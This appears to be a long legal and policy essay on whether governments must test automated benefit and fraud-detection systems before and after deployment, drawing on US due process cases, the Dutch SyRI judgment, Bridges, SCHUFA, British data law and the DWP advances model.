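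An agency can reuse the 100-case test for this. Each month, experts review 100 random decisions and raise the alarm if they find three or more errors. If the error rate has risen from 1 percent to 6 percent, they have a 94 percent chance of noticing in the first month. If it stays at 1 percent, they will raise about one false alarm a year. At $180 a case, the reviews cost $216,000 a year.

Monitoring also changes how much an agency should spend before deployment. If monitoring lets the agency find a defect and stop the system within two months instead of a year, N falls from 50,000 decisions to about 8,300, and the value of the earlier test falls from $450,000 to $75,000. The $250,000 study no longer pays for itself, although the $18,000 test probably does. But if the defect is there, about 400 people will get a wrong decision before the agency stops the system. That may be acceptable if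 the mistake delays a payment by a week, but not if a family could lose its home.

Language models add another difficulty because a vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the web page. In their 2025 audit, Ho and colleagues tested state benefits chatbots and found that they could give wrong answers. Most of the chatbots showed no public sign of having started with a limited pilot, and the researchers could find no public accuracy figures for them. Such an audit is valuable, but its results apply to the versions online at the time. A newer model may be better on average but still give a wrong answer to a question that the old one got right, such as one about student eligibility.

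An agency can protect itself with the least effort by keeping a fixed set of questions with expert answers and rerunning it before accepting any update. If the new version answers 30 of 1,000 questions differently, experts only need to read those 30. The agency should keep some questions secret from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the model to pass. It also needs a contract that lets it refuse the update. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance on buying AI encourages federal agencies to make vendors return to the previous version if a new one falls short.

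## Whether the US Constitution requires testing before deployment

No US court appears to have ruled that an agency must measure a system's error rate before using it on people. Ho and colleagues argue that the Constitution's due process clause already requires agencies to evaluate any AI system that meaningfully affects whether people get or lose benefits. They say an agency that deploys one without evaluating it first is probably breaking the law.

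### The argument step by step

Their argument has five steps:

1. People who qualify for a benefit have a property right in it, so the government can't take it without due process.
2. A new system changes the risk that the government will take it wrongly.
3. An agency that hasn't measured this risk can't weigh it against the other *Mathews* factors.
4. Testing is one of the additional safeguards that the second factor covers, because it can stop an agency from adopting a tool that makes more mistakes.
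5. When a wrong decision costs people a lot, testing is worth more than it costs.

The step about measurement is the most original. Under *Mathews*, courts weigh the risk of error under the existing procedure and the value of a further safeguard, and an agency that has run no tests has neither figure. Gilman gives the example of the District of Columbia's human services department, which adopted a fraud detection system from Thomson Reuters. In response to a public records request, the department said it had no documents on testing the system's accuracy, so nobody, including the people running the program, could put a value on its p₀.

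### Mashaw's two articles

Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), which Ho and colleagues cite as support, that due process includes quality control. He wanted the law to focus more on how an agency assures the quality of all its decisions and less on the remedies one person can win in court. Appeals probably do little for overall accuracy, because an agency can correct each case it loses without asking why it made the mistake. A quality control program would review a sample of all decisions, including those nobody contested, and trace the errors to their causes.

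Some later scholars make a similar argument about software. According to Gilman, Aziz Huq thinks better design and lawsuits against whole systems will do more good than human review of individual cases. A hearing officer with one claimant's file is unlikely to discover that the developers chose bad training data, and couldn't fix the problem even if they did.

Two years after his first article, Mashaw criticized the *Mathews* test itself in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976). He objected that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values that due process exists to serve. Accuracy is only one of those values. Claimants also have an interest in being treated with dignity and in understanding how officials reached their decision, and the test's three factors include neither.

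This criticism is a problem for anyone who bases a duty to test on *Mathews*. If the *Mathews* test is too narrow because it values little besides accuracy, so is a validation study that measures only accuracy. Ho and colleagues accept this, and want agencies to use surveys and focus groups to find out whether claimants can understand and use the system. Surveys are worth doing, but they can't replace a hearing.

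In later work, Mashaw also placed responsibility for quality mainly with the agency's own rules and management rather than with judges. Someone could therefore agree with him that agencies ought to test their systems and still doubt that claimants should be able to sue agencies that don't.

### Idaho's budget tool

The best support for the argument is a ruling from Idaho. The state's Medicaid program, which provides public health coverage for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of an institution. About 3,600 people took part. The state cut some of their budgets in 2011, and participants sued in January 2012. Officials refused to disclose the formula behind the cuts, calling it a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that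 represents the participants.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Chief Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described how the software worked. An assessor visited each participant, filled in a form of about six pages on matters such as eating, dressing and mobility, and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, before further adjustments. She then had to plan a year of care within the total.

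The data behind these amounts were poor. The state began with 3,512 participant records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nobody in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, a loss of 79 percent. Winmill wrote that errors had removed 66 percent of the original sample, but that is roughly the share lost after the state discarded the first 1,300. One region of the state was also substantially underrepresented.

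The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and that nobody was controlling quality. His reply is sound, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't help if records are missing for a systematic reason, such as a change in how one region kept its files.

State employees estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little, or roughly 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but this didn't help those whose budgets were too small, and the state had never checked how many there were. It also knew it should recalculate the tool every year but hadn't done so. A program manager testified that the department had always intended to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal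 advice once the lawsuit was under way.

The state had also abolished a process in which staff could reconsider the tool's figure. Staff had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. The tool's error rate was probably lower, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask, but the figure was still a clear warning. The remaining appeals were hard to use. Participants had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", which no rule defined, and the state did not tell them why it had turned them down. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help.

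Winmill used the *Mathews* factors to decide what the appeals needed. He required a written definition of "health and safety", reasons for each refusal and a competent person to help each participant. The state had barred participants from using the copyrighted booklet that assessors used for scoring at hearings, partly because the publisher feared losing sales. Winmill held that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest, which a protective order could mostly safeguard.

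He then held that the tool violated due process because it was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property. He gave the state 90 days to work out a plan with the participants' lawyers for improving the tool and regularly testing its accuracy.

The ruling supports much of the argument, because Winmill, a federal district judge, treated the absence of testing as a constitutional problem and regular testing as part of the remedy. But the state had been using the tool for years, so the ruling doesn't establish a duty to test before deployment. Winmill ordered testing because the evidence already showed that the tool was bad, and an agency with a tool that nobody has examined is in a different position. He also didn't weigh the cost of a study against its value, and he said only that he was not requiring perfection, not what error rate would be acceptable. Other courts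 don't have to follow a district judge's ruling.

Results have been slow to come. In 2016, the court approved a settlement that required the state to develop a new system. Eight years later, it appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps a court carry out its orders, to speed up the work. In November 2025, the ACLU of Idaho reported that the state still had not put a fair system in place. The group represents a party in the case, so it isn't neutral, but the appointment of a special master also suggests that the work was going poorly.

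Litigation was also an expensive way to find the faults. Winmill awarded the participants' lawyers $400,234 in interim fees for four years of work. At the earlier examples' price of $180 per expert answer, that money would have paid for checking about 2,200 budgets.

### What the courts decided about MiDAS

The Michigan lawsuits over MiDAS did not settle whether the Constitution requires testing before deployment, even though the system was untested in the relevant sense and wrong most of the time. Published accounts sometimes give the impression that the lawsuits did settle it.

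In the federal case, the trial judge refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone accused, so only four women's individual claims against two agency supervisors remained. The appeals court's opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, depends on when each woman lost property. MiDAS accused them after their benefits had ended. The agency then sent notices, allowed 30 days for a protest and offered several levels of appeal. It took tax refunds, garnished wages or refused new benefits only months or years later. The majority concluded that the computer's fraud finding was an internal step that did not deprive anyone of property.

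The two supervisors also had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier decisions had clearly established. *Goldberg* concerned people whose payments stopped before they could be heard, and the majority found no decision that clearly covered recovering benefits already paid, after notice and a chance to appeal. The majority therefore ruled for the supervisors without deciding whether the notices and questionnaires were constitutional. Gilman writes that the court saw the system's faults as failings of policy and not of constitutional law, but the court did not go that far.

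The court's majority wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program make findings about a person's intent, or to spread income evenly over a quarter. But it also wrote that technology had nothing to do with the case and that it would have reached the same result if staff had done everything by hand. The outcome depended on whether each woman had notice and an opportunity to respond before the agency took her money, so a very high error rate made no difference.

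One judge dissented from this part of the decision, arguing that the deprivation happened when the agency found the women guilty and imposed the penalties, so notice and a hearing had to come first. The judge also wrote that qualified immunity protects all but the incompetent and those who knowingly break the law, and that the supervisors seemed to be offering their own incompetence as an excuse.

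Immunity is a particular obstacle for claims about new technology because few earlier decisions exist, so officials usually win. If the court doesn't say whether they violated the Constitution, the next claimant has no precedent either. But immunity doesn't protect officials from an order to change what they are doing, which is the kind the Idaho participants obtained.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can sue the state for money if it violates their rights under the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Ho and colleagues cite this decision when they write that the Michigan Court of Appeals ultimately found that the agency's use of untested automated decisions violated the state constitution, but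 the decision contains no such finding.

The agency had asked the courts to dismiss the claim before trial, so the justices had to assume that everything in the complaint was true. They held that the claimants could recover damages if they proved their allegations, and sent the case back. The state then agreed to the $20 million settlement, so the claimants never had to prove them. The settlement averaged about $6,250 for each of the 3,200 people covered, before legal costs.

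Grant Bauserman's experience, as he alleged it, also shows a weakness in the federal court's reliance on appeals, because a right to appeal before losing property gives little protection if the agency collects before it reads the appeal. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested on time. The hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which still took his tax refund the following June. In September the agency reviewed the information he had submitted, concluded that he had done nothing wrong and declared its earlier findings void.

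*Bauserman* may still lead to more testing, because it made untested systems riskier for Michigan's budget. If a $250,000 study reduces the chance of a $20 million settlement by 1.25 percentage points, it pays for itself. But officials may not do this calculation, since the settlement came years after the launch decision and somebody else paid it.

### Houston, Tennessee and Missouri

Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's statistical model, which estimated how much each teacher had contributed to students' test scores. The company kept the model secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right and could lose their jobs over a wrong one. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss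 teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

The same judge rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. For that kind of claim, a government may use a crude measure as long as it is reasonably connected to a legitimate aim. The Houston ruling therefore gives more support to a right to check one's own result than to a duty to validate the model. With only the right to check, a teacher might be able to confirm that the company had calculated her score correctly without learning whether the score measured good teaching.

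In a broader case, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a federal judge found in 2024 that Tennessee's Medicaid agency had violated the Medicaid statute, due process and disability law in the way it ended people's coverage. Its eligibility software had loaded wrong data and assigned people to the wrong households. Testing on old cases could probably have exposed these faults. But the claimants didn't have to rely on the Constitution alone, because Medicaid law requires a state to consider every ground on which a person might be eligible before it ends coverage.

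In the most recent of these rulings, the August 2026 appeal in the Missouri food aid case, the court upheld the due process ruling for two applicants but canceled the statewide order. The cancellation weakens the example set by the trial judge's demands for data on call waits and denials, which Ho and colleagues had offered as a model for future lawsuits. The Idaho court could order changes for everyone because it had certified a class, meaning that the named participants represented all the others. Lawyers who want a court to order testing will probably need a class too, but the Michigan claimants failed to get one in federal court because their circumstances differed too much.

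### Where the argument holds and where it doesn't

For people who already receive benefits, the property right is the most secure step in the constitutional argument. The federal appeals court confirmed that right for the Idaho participants in 2015. The Supreme Court has not decided whether first-time applicants have it too, although many lower courts have held that they do. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone not to apply is even harder to challenge, because the government has neither taken nor refused anything.

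Timing is a bigger difficulty. The federal judges in *Cahoo* and the Michigan Supreme Court, in an earlier ruling in Bauserman's case, agreed that the injury occurs when the government takes property. Before deployment no one has lost any property, so it is hard to find someone who can sue when testing would do the most good. Someone who could prove that a loss was imminent might get a court order in time, but they would need to know about the system and have evidence that it was faulty, which in most cases only the missing test could provide.

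The claim that an agency can't balance without measuring is persuasive as advice but overstates the law. Powell decided *Mathews* without a reliable error rate, and Posner made up the error rates in his parking ticket case. *Mathews* also sets out how judges should weigh the factors, but doesn't clearly require an agency to weigh them in advance. It would be easier to defend a narrower claim about deference. Powell gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgment of administrators, and a court could reasonably refuse to defer to administrators who had never looked at how their system performed. An agency would then still be free not to test, but would lose much of its advantage in court.

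Whether testing counts as a procedural safeguard is also uncertain. Notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker apply to a particular person's case, and a validation study doesn't. But courts have already required some protections that apply to everyone at once. Winmill treated clear written standards as a procedural protection because they reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions. Evidence that a tool works reduces the same risk, so requiring testing would not extend his reasoning far.

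Whether testing is worth its cost depends on the stakes and the number of cases. Winmill noted that a few points on the assessment could change an Idaho participant's budget by thousands of dollars. If a $250,000 study had restored $2,500 of care a year to each of 100 people, the care restored in the first year would have equaled the study's cost. The same study would be hard to justify for a program with 50 participants, and a constitutional rule would need to allow for that.

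### General policies and individual hearings

Critics can also object that choosing software is a general policy, and that people affected by a general policy have no right to be heard about it individually. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court allowed Colorado officials to raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing the owners. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to many people, they can't all have a direct say in it, and that their power over those who make the rules protects them.

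This would be a good answer to claimants who demanded a hearing on which software to buy, but it is a weaker answer to a demand for testing, because testing involves no individual hearings. The claimants complain that the agency uses an unreliable method to decide facts about them personally, such as whether they lied on a form. New York's procedure in *Goldberg* was also a general policy, but the Court still examined whether it was good enough to decide individual cases.

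The distinction is less clear when the software contains a policy choice. It is partly up to elected officials how many hours of care to provide for a given disability, and no test can show that they chose the right number. A court could require Idaho to test whether its tool predicts the cost of the care participants need, but it would have much less basis for deciding how generous the program should be.

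### Judges, private firms and late remedies

Judges know little about running benefits programs or designing studies. Ho and colleagues concede this, and criticize the Michigan litigation for concentrating on the wording of notices and neglecting how the agency could have built a better system. They propose that judges specify the results due process requires and let agencies work out how to achieve them. Idaho's experience suggests that even this can take a very long time. An order to measure and publish an error rate would be easier to supervise than an order to build a fair system, because a judge can check whether the agency has published the figure.

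Private companies build most of these systems, but the due process clause binds only the government and those whose actions courts attribute to it. In *Cahoo*, the trial judge held that two of the companies behind MiDAS could count as state actors. Gilman explains that staff of one company, CSG, shared offices and reporting lines with the agency and used state email addresses. The other, FAST, helped draft the notices and trained state employees. The two companies later settled with the remaining claimants for a total of $180,000.

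Gilman points out that this reasoning gives agencies a bad incentive. The companies were exposed to constitutional claims because they worked closely with the state. A vendor that sells a finished product to an agency that asks no questions is less likely to count as a state actor, although that arrangement is more dangerous for claimants. The agency remains bound by the Constitution whatever it buys, but it may not have the information needed to test the software, and it can't produce in court what the vendor never gave it. In practice, a constitutional duty to test would require agencies to buy software only on terms that allow testing.

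Gilman complains that remedies arrive years after the harm, and the same would be true of a duty to test if claimants had to enforce it in court. But if a constitutional ruling led an agency's own lawyers to insist on a test, most of its benefit would come before anyone sued. The Idaho department's lawyers gave the opposite advice, and a clear duty would have made that advice harder to give.

### A more favorable view of automation

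Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are much more optimistic about automated decisions. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they argue that existing US law, including due process, leaves room for agencies to use machine learning. The *Mathews* factors favor accurate and inexpensive procedures, which a good statistical model provides. On this view, an agency whose model makes fewer mistakes than its staff should have little trouble satisfying the due process clause, and continuing to rely on staff decisions instead might one day weaken the agency's position under that clause.

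Coglianese and Lehr's optimism is reasonable for systems that have been shown to work, but it doesn't help an agency that has bought a model and only hopes it is better. To win the *Mathews* argument on accuracy, the agency needs the error rates of both the model and human decision-makers. Their defense of automation therefore depends on much the same evidence that Ho and colleagues want to require. The two sides disagree mainly about how worried to be, which matters less once an agency has those error rates.

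### The ban on arbitrary agency action

Claimants may have an easier case under ordinary legislation. The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and states have similar laws for their own agencies. In a 1983 case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court explained that this standard requires an agency to examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem and connect the facts to its choice. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency that deploys AI without evaluating it has failed to consider how often the system makes mistakes, whom they affect and whether the benefits exceed the costs.

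This argument avoids several difficulties with the constitutional one. A claimant doesn't have to prove a property right, and the court reviews the agency's reasons for adopting the system instead of the notices one person received. It also fits the idea of scaling tests to the stakes, because a decision that is reasonable for a scheduling tool might be unreasonable for a tool that cuts off income.

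The precedents are mixed. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a land agency's conclusions because no hard data supported them. In 2011 another struck down a financial regulation because the agency had not properly assessed its likely effects, although a statute specifically required that agency to consider them. Benefits statutes also require timely and accurate decisions, so the same reasoning might apply to them. In 2024, however, a third court upheld the approval of an offshore wind project despite complaints that the agency had ignored studies on the risk to whales. The Supreme Court has also barred judges from requiring agencies to follow rulemaking procedures beyond those in the Act.

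Ho and colleagues also discuss a ruling on advertisements for health products. A federal appeals court refused to let the Federal Trade Commission demand two randomized trials before a company could claim that its product treated a disease, but accepted a demand for one. They infer that courts dislike rigid testing rules and will accept proportionate ones. The analogy is loose, because the case concerned how much evidence the government may demand from a company that wants to speak, rather than how much the government must gather before it acts.

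Several of the cited decisions went against agencies that had ignored or misused studies they already had. If courts are harder on an agency that ignores a bad result than on one that never tested, officials have a reason not to test. Idaho's lawyers seem to have reasoned this way when they advised the department to stop testing. Courts can remove this incentive only by requiring agencies to justify a decision not to test.

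Ho and colleagues say that due process requires evaluation before deployment, but they want any duty based on the ban on arbitrary action to emphasize continuing assessment over "front-loaded predeployment testing". They argue that a heavy burden on new tools alone would protect bad existing processes, and that laboratory results may not predict how a chatbot will handle real claimants' questions. They would therefore exempt small pilots with safeguards, let an agency measure its human baseline while it introduces the tool, and accept any reasonable method of evaluation. Basic accuracy tests followed by monitoring would usually be enough.

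This is sensible for a chatbot or a tool that can only speed up approvals, where early mistakes are few and an agency can correct them. It is less convincing for a system like MiDAS, because continuing assessment would have found the faults only after the first people had received bills for thousands of dollars. Continuing assessment is also harder to enforce in court. Judges reviewing for arbitrariness normally examine a particular decision on the evidence the agency had at the time, and although launching a system may count as such a decision, gradually failing to keep checking it doesn't.

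Even the launch may escape review if a court regards the software as an internal tool. Arkansas's highest court took a different view in a case Gilman describes. The state had replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm that set hours of home care for people with disabilities, and those who sued had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours. Some went without food or lay in soiled clothes. In 2017 the court ruled that the state should have given the public notice of the change and a chance to comment. The state then adopted the same algorithm through an emergency rule, and in 2019 the court upheld it. Public comment might have exposed the problem, but the 2017 ruling did not require the algorithm to work well.

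Purchasing rules are another basis for testing. Federal regulations require agencies to describe a test program in their plans for major purchases, and allow them to require tests of an initial version before committing to the rest. These regulations don't bind the states directly, though many states have modeled their own on them. The federal rules also protect the government as a buyer, so a claimant harmed by a badly chosen system may have no right to enforce them. Coglianese and Erik Lampmann nevertheless favor using contracts to hold vendors accountable, as Gilman notes, and an agency can do that without waiting for a court.

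Ho and colleagues acknowledge that none of these sources of law contains an explicit, binding requirement to evaluate AI systems, especially against a human baseline. They would prefer a statute, which could also fund the evaluations. They draw some hope from the IRS, which Congress told in 1998 to judge its employees partly on fair treatment of taxpayers. Within a few years, the agency was using the accuracy of its telephone advice as one measure of its own performance.

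## How courts outside the United States have treated untested systems

A US claimant usually has to show that the government took property from her, and nobody has lost any before the system is deployed. Europeans can often sue earlier, because a government already interferes with their right to private life when it collects and analyzes their personal data. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK as well as the members of the EU, protects that right. A government may interfere with it only under a sufficiently clear law, for a legitimate aim, and no further than is "necessary in a democratic society".

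### Proportionality and the Mathews test

European courts judge necessity largely by proportionality. British judges split that test into four questions, which the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a case about face recognition, takes from an earlier ruling:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
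3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community, given how severe its consequences are?

Under the *Mathews* test, a court takes a government program as given and decides whether to add a safeguard. A court applying proportionality can stop the program even if it never makes a mistake. Suppose a city wants to catch people who claim benefits as single while living with a partner. Its software reads the bank statements and phone locations of 100,000 claimants, finds 500 false claims and accuses nobody wrongly. Comparing two address registers would have found 450. A further safeguard would have no value under *Mathews*, because there are no erroneous deprivations to prevent. Under proportionality, the city would still have to justify tracking the phones of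 about 99,500 other people to catch 50 more.

An untested system should also be hard to justify on the second and fourth questions. A model that picks claimants no better than chance does not help fight fraud, so it has no benefit that could justify the intrusion. But judges give governments some latitude on these questions, and in the best-known welfare case they did not ask for proof that the system worked.

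### The Dutch SyRI judgment

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), or "system risk indication", let Dutch public bodies pool their records to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labor law. It was separate from the risk model in the childcare benefits scandal. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) reconstruct how a SyRI project worked. The participating bodies and the social affairs ministry chose a risk model. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, combined the files and ran the model. It restored the names only in suspicious cases and passed those cases to the ministry. Ministry analysts then decided which people to report to the participating bodies as worth investigating.

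The law allowed 17 categories of data, and The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to think of personal data that they left out. The state told the court that each risk indicator carried a number of points, and that anyone whose total passed a cut-off became a potential hit. Rarer indicators carried more points, which is a questionable way to look for fraud because rare circumstances aren't necessarily suspicious. One official example of a warning sign was a person with several garages registering several vehicles in a short time. Such a person could be hiding assets or repairing old cars, and only checking real cases would show how often each was true.

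Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued over SyRI. They argued, among other things, that its projects had produced nothing and that the system was therefore useless against fraud. The court rejected this argument. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and held that European case law does not require a government to show beforehand that such a system works. The judgment therefore did not create a duty to prove effectiveness, although people often cite it as a victory over untested software.

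The state lost because nobody outside it could check its claims about the system. It assured the court that inspectors had validated the risk models and verified the indicators in practice. But it kept the models and indicators secret to stop people from adjusting their behavior to avoid detection, and it gave the judges no objective information they could use to check its assurance. The judges could not establish what kind of software SyRI was. The state described a simple decision tree, while the claimants described data mining and self-learning algorithms.

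The secrecy of the indicators and the model mattered most for discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in areas it regarded as problem districts, and the court saw a real risk that the system would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The judges could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk because they could not see the indicators or the model. Officials did check the hits for false positives, but the court found this insufficient because the state also kept the method of final selection secret. The state did not automatically tell people that SyRI had reported them, although a report could stay on file for two years. On February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

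In effect, the judgment stops a government from relying on validation that it won't let anyone verify, but leaves open who must be able to verify it. The judges refused to order the state to publish the risk models, and wrote that other legal safeguards might make up for the secrecy. They objected that no independent third party had reviewed whether each project was necessary. A confidential audit by outside experts might therefore have saved SyRI, though the court did not say so. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that the ruling depends heavily on its facts and offers little guidance on fraud detection in general. The court itself stated that risk profiles do not always violate Article 8.

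### Bridges and the duty to look for bias

The British case came closer to requiring validation, although it mainly concerned policing and its most useful part did not depend on proportionality. South Wales Police had been trying out software that compared the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged two uses of it, in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and outside an arena in 2018. The Court of Appeal found that the use violated Article 8 because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

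The judges rejected Bridges's argument on proportionality. The system almost immediately deleted the face data of people it didn't match, so the effect on him was negligible. His lawyers wanted the court to count the effect on everyone else who had walked past too. The judges replied that this was "not a question of simple multiplication", because a tiny effect does not gain weight when many people experience it.

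That reasoning seems to conflict only partly with the case for large validation studies, which multiplies the expected loss per case by the number of cases, N. The judges accepted that a court might weigh the effect on everybody if someone challenged a general policy instead of two specific deployments. A false fraud debt also has more than a negligible effect on each person who receives one. Their reasoning does support the philosophers who deny that trivial losses to many people can add up to a serious one.

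Bridges won on a different ground, the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that the police had never found out whether the software was biased against women or ethnic minorities, though he did not claim that it was. A lower court had rejected this argument because it had no evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal thought that reasoning was backwards, since the duty exists to make an authority look for discrimination it might otherwise miss.

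The police argued, among other things, that people, including at least one police officer, checked every match before anyone approached a member of the public. The judges replied that humans also misidentify faces, and that checking individual matches does not show an authority whether its software is biased.

The police also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, which he thought showed no bias.

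| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 188 | 102 |
| Correct | 64 | 18 |
| False | 124 | 84 |
| False, as a share of alerts | 66% | 82% |

These are false accusation shares, and the court recognized that they couldn't show whether the software was biased without knowing who had walked past the cameras. If 100,000 people walked past and half were women, the software wrongly flagged 0.25 percent of the men and 0.17 percent of the women. If only a quarter were women, the figures were 0.17 percent of the men and 0.34 percent of the women, so the apparent bias reverses. The ethnicity figures were even less informative because white northern Europeans made up 98.5 percent of the false alerts, leaving about three for everyone else. The police could not recover the missing totals because the system deleted the data to protect privacy, but the court held that the software still needed testing.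 A police force could test it without recording crowds, for instance by having volunteers of known sex and ethnicity walk past a camera.

The manufacturer's assurances did not satisfy the court. An employee said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company withheld the details as commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable but held that an authority cannot delegate its equality duty. The police had to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. An agency that accepts a contract without a right to test may therefore be unable to meet this duty under British law.

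The judges wrote that the police had the same duty even though they were only running a trial, and that gathering relevant information may be even more important during a trial. This is in tension with the case for exempting small pilots from testing. The two are compatible if an agency first tests for bias on volunteers or old cases and then uses the pilot to measure what that test can't show. The duty also requires only reasonable steps, which depend on the context, so a small pilot may need less investigation than a national program.

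*Bridges* is still much narrower than a general duty to validate. It governs only how an authority reaches its decision, so an authority that measured a disparity and considered it seriously might lawfully carry on. The court set no acceptable error rate. The duty also concerns protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability, so software that wrongly accused every group at the same rate would satisfy it. In practice, though, an agency can't compare errors between groups without measuring them, and doing so for a system like MiDAS would have revealed that most accusations were wrong. Unlike the Idaho participants, Bridges also didn't have to prove that the tool was bad before a court would insist on testing.

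### SCHUFA and solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions more directly. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency would normally need an authorizing law.

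The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for an organization to avoid the rule by having software produce a score and somebody else make the final decision. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions. The banks couldn't explain the scores because they hadn't calculated them.

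The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The case concerned a company that supplied banks, but the same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose staff almost always follow a fraud score. An agency that wanted to stay outside Article 22 would then need evidence of how its staff use the score. A low override rate, like the 4 percent in the Polish job centers, would count against the agency. The court did not say what rate would be high enough.

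Where a law permits solely automated decisions, its safeguards must include suitable statistical methods and measures to minimize errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. An organization that never measured its errors would struggle to show that it had minimized them. But the EU judges did not say when an organization must measure its errors or how few are acceptable. The German statute in the case was more specific, allowing businesses to use scores only if the data were demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognized statistical method. The German court doubted that this statute was compatible with EU law, and the EU judges left that question for the German court to decide. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, which regulates some of these systems before deployment.

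### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has now replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since February 5, 2026, the Act has let organizations use software alone for most significant decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which matters for welfare because disability benefits depend on health information.

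In return, an organization must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and have a human intervene. These protections apply to individual automated decisions. They don't require the organization to measure how often the software is wrong, though ministers can add safeguards by regulation. A right to contest a decision may do little for a claimant who doesn't suspect a mistake, as the low appeal rates in Michigan suggest.

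The British rule also depends on what counts as human review. A decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or do not qualify. A review that qualifies under these regulations may still fail to improve decisions if the reviewer is inattentive and misses errors.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine software that hides a prediction from the official when the model is uncertain, so that the official decides alone. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little data, so more people from those groups would face slower and less consistent decisions. They think this well-meant form of human review could be unlawful discrimination. They think showing the prediction with a warning is more likely to pass the proportionality test in equality law, because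 it pursues the same aim while withholding less information. But they don't know whether the warning would lead to better decisions, so it needs testing too.

### Scoring Universal Credit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. A machine learning model scores the requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to staff, who approve or refuse them. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

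Some of the design is unusually good. The department mixes randomly chosen requests with those the model flags, and staff don't know which are which, so they can't defer to the model. The department can also compare the model's choices with the random ones, and the model was about three times as good at finding fraud. Legitimate requests that it flagged took a median of one day longer to pay.

A model that is three times better than chance at finding fraud can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. If 5 in 100 random requests were fraudulent, 15 in 100 flagged ones would be, and the other 85 would be honest. That may be acceptable if honest people face only a day's delay, but not if staff are quick to refuse requests, since people who need an advance are probably short of money. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a critic who points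 out that the department justifies the model as necessary and proportionate partly by citing this effectiveness and the scale of the fraud.

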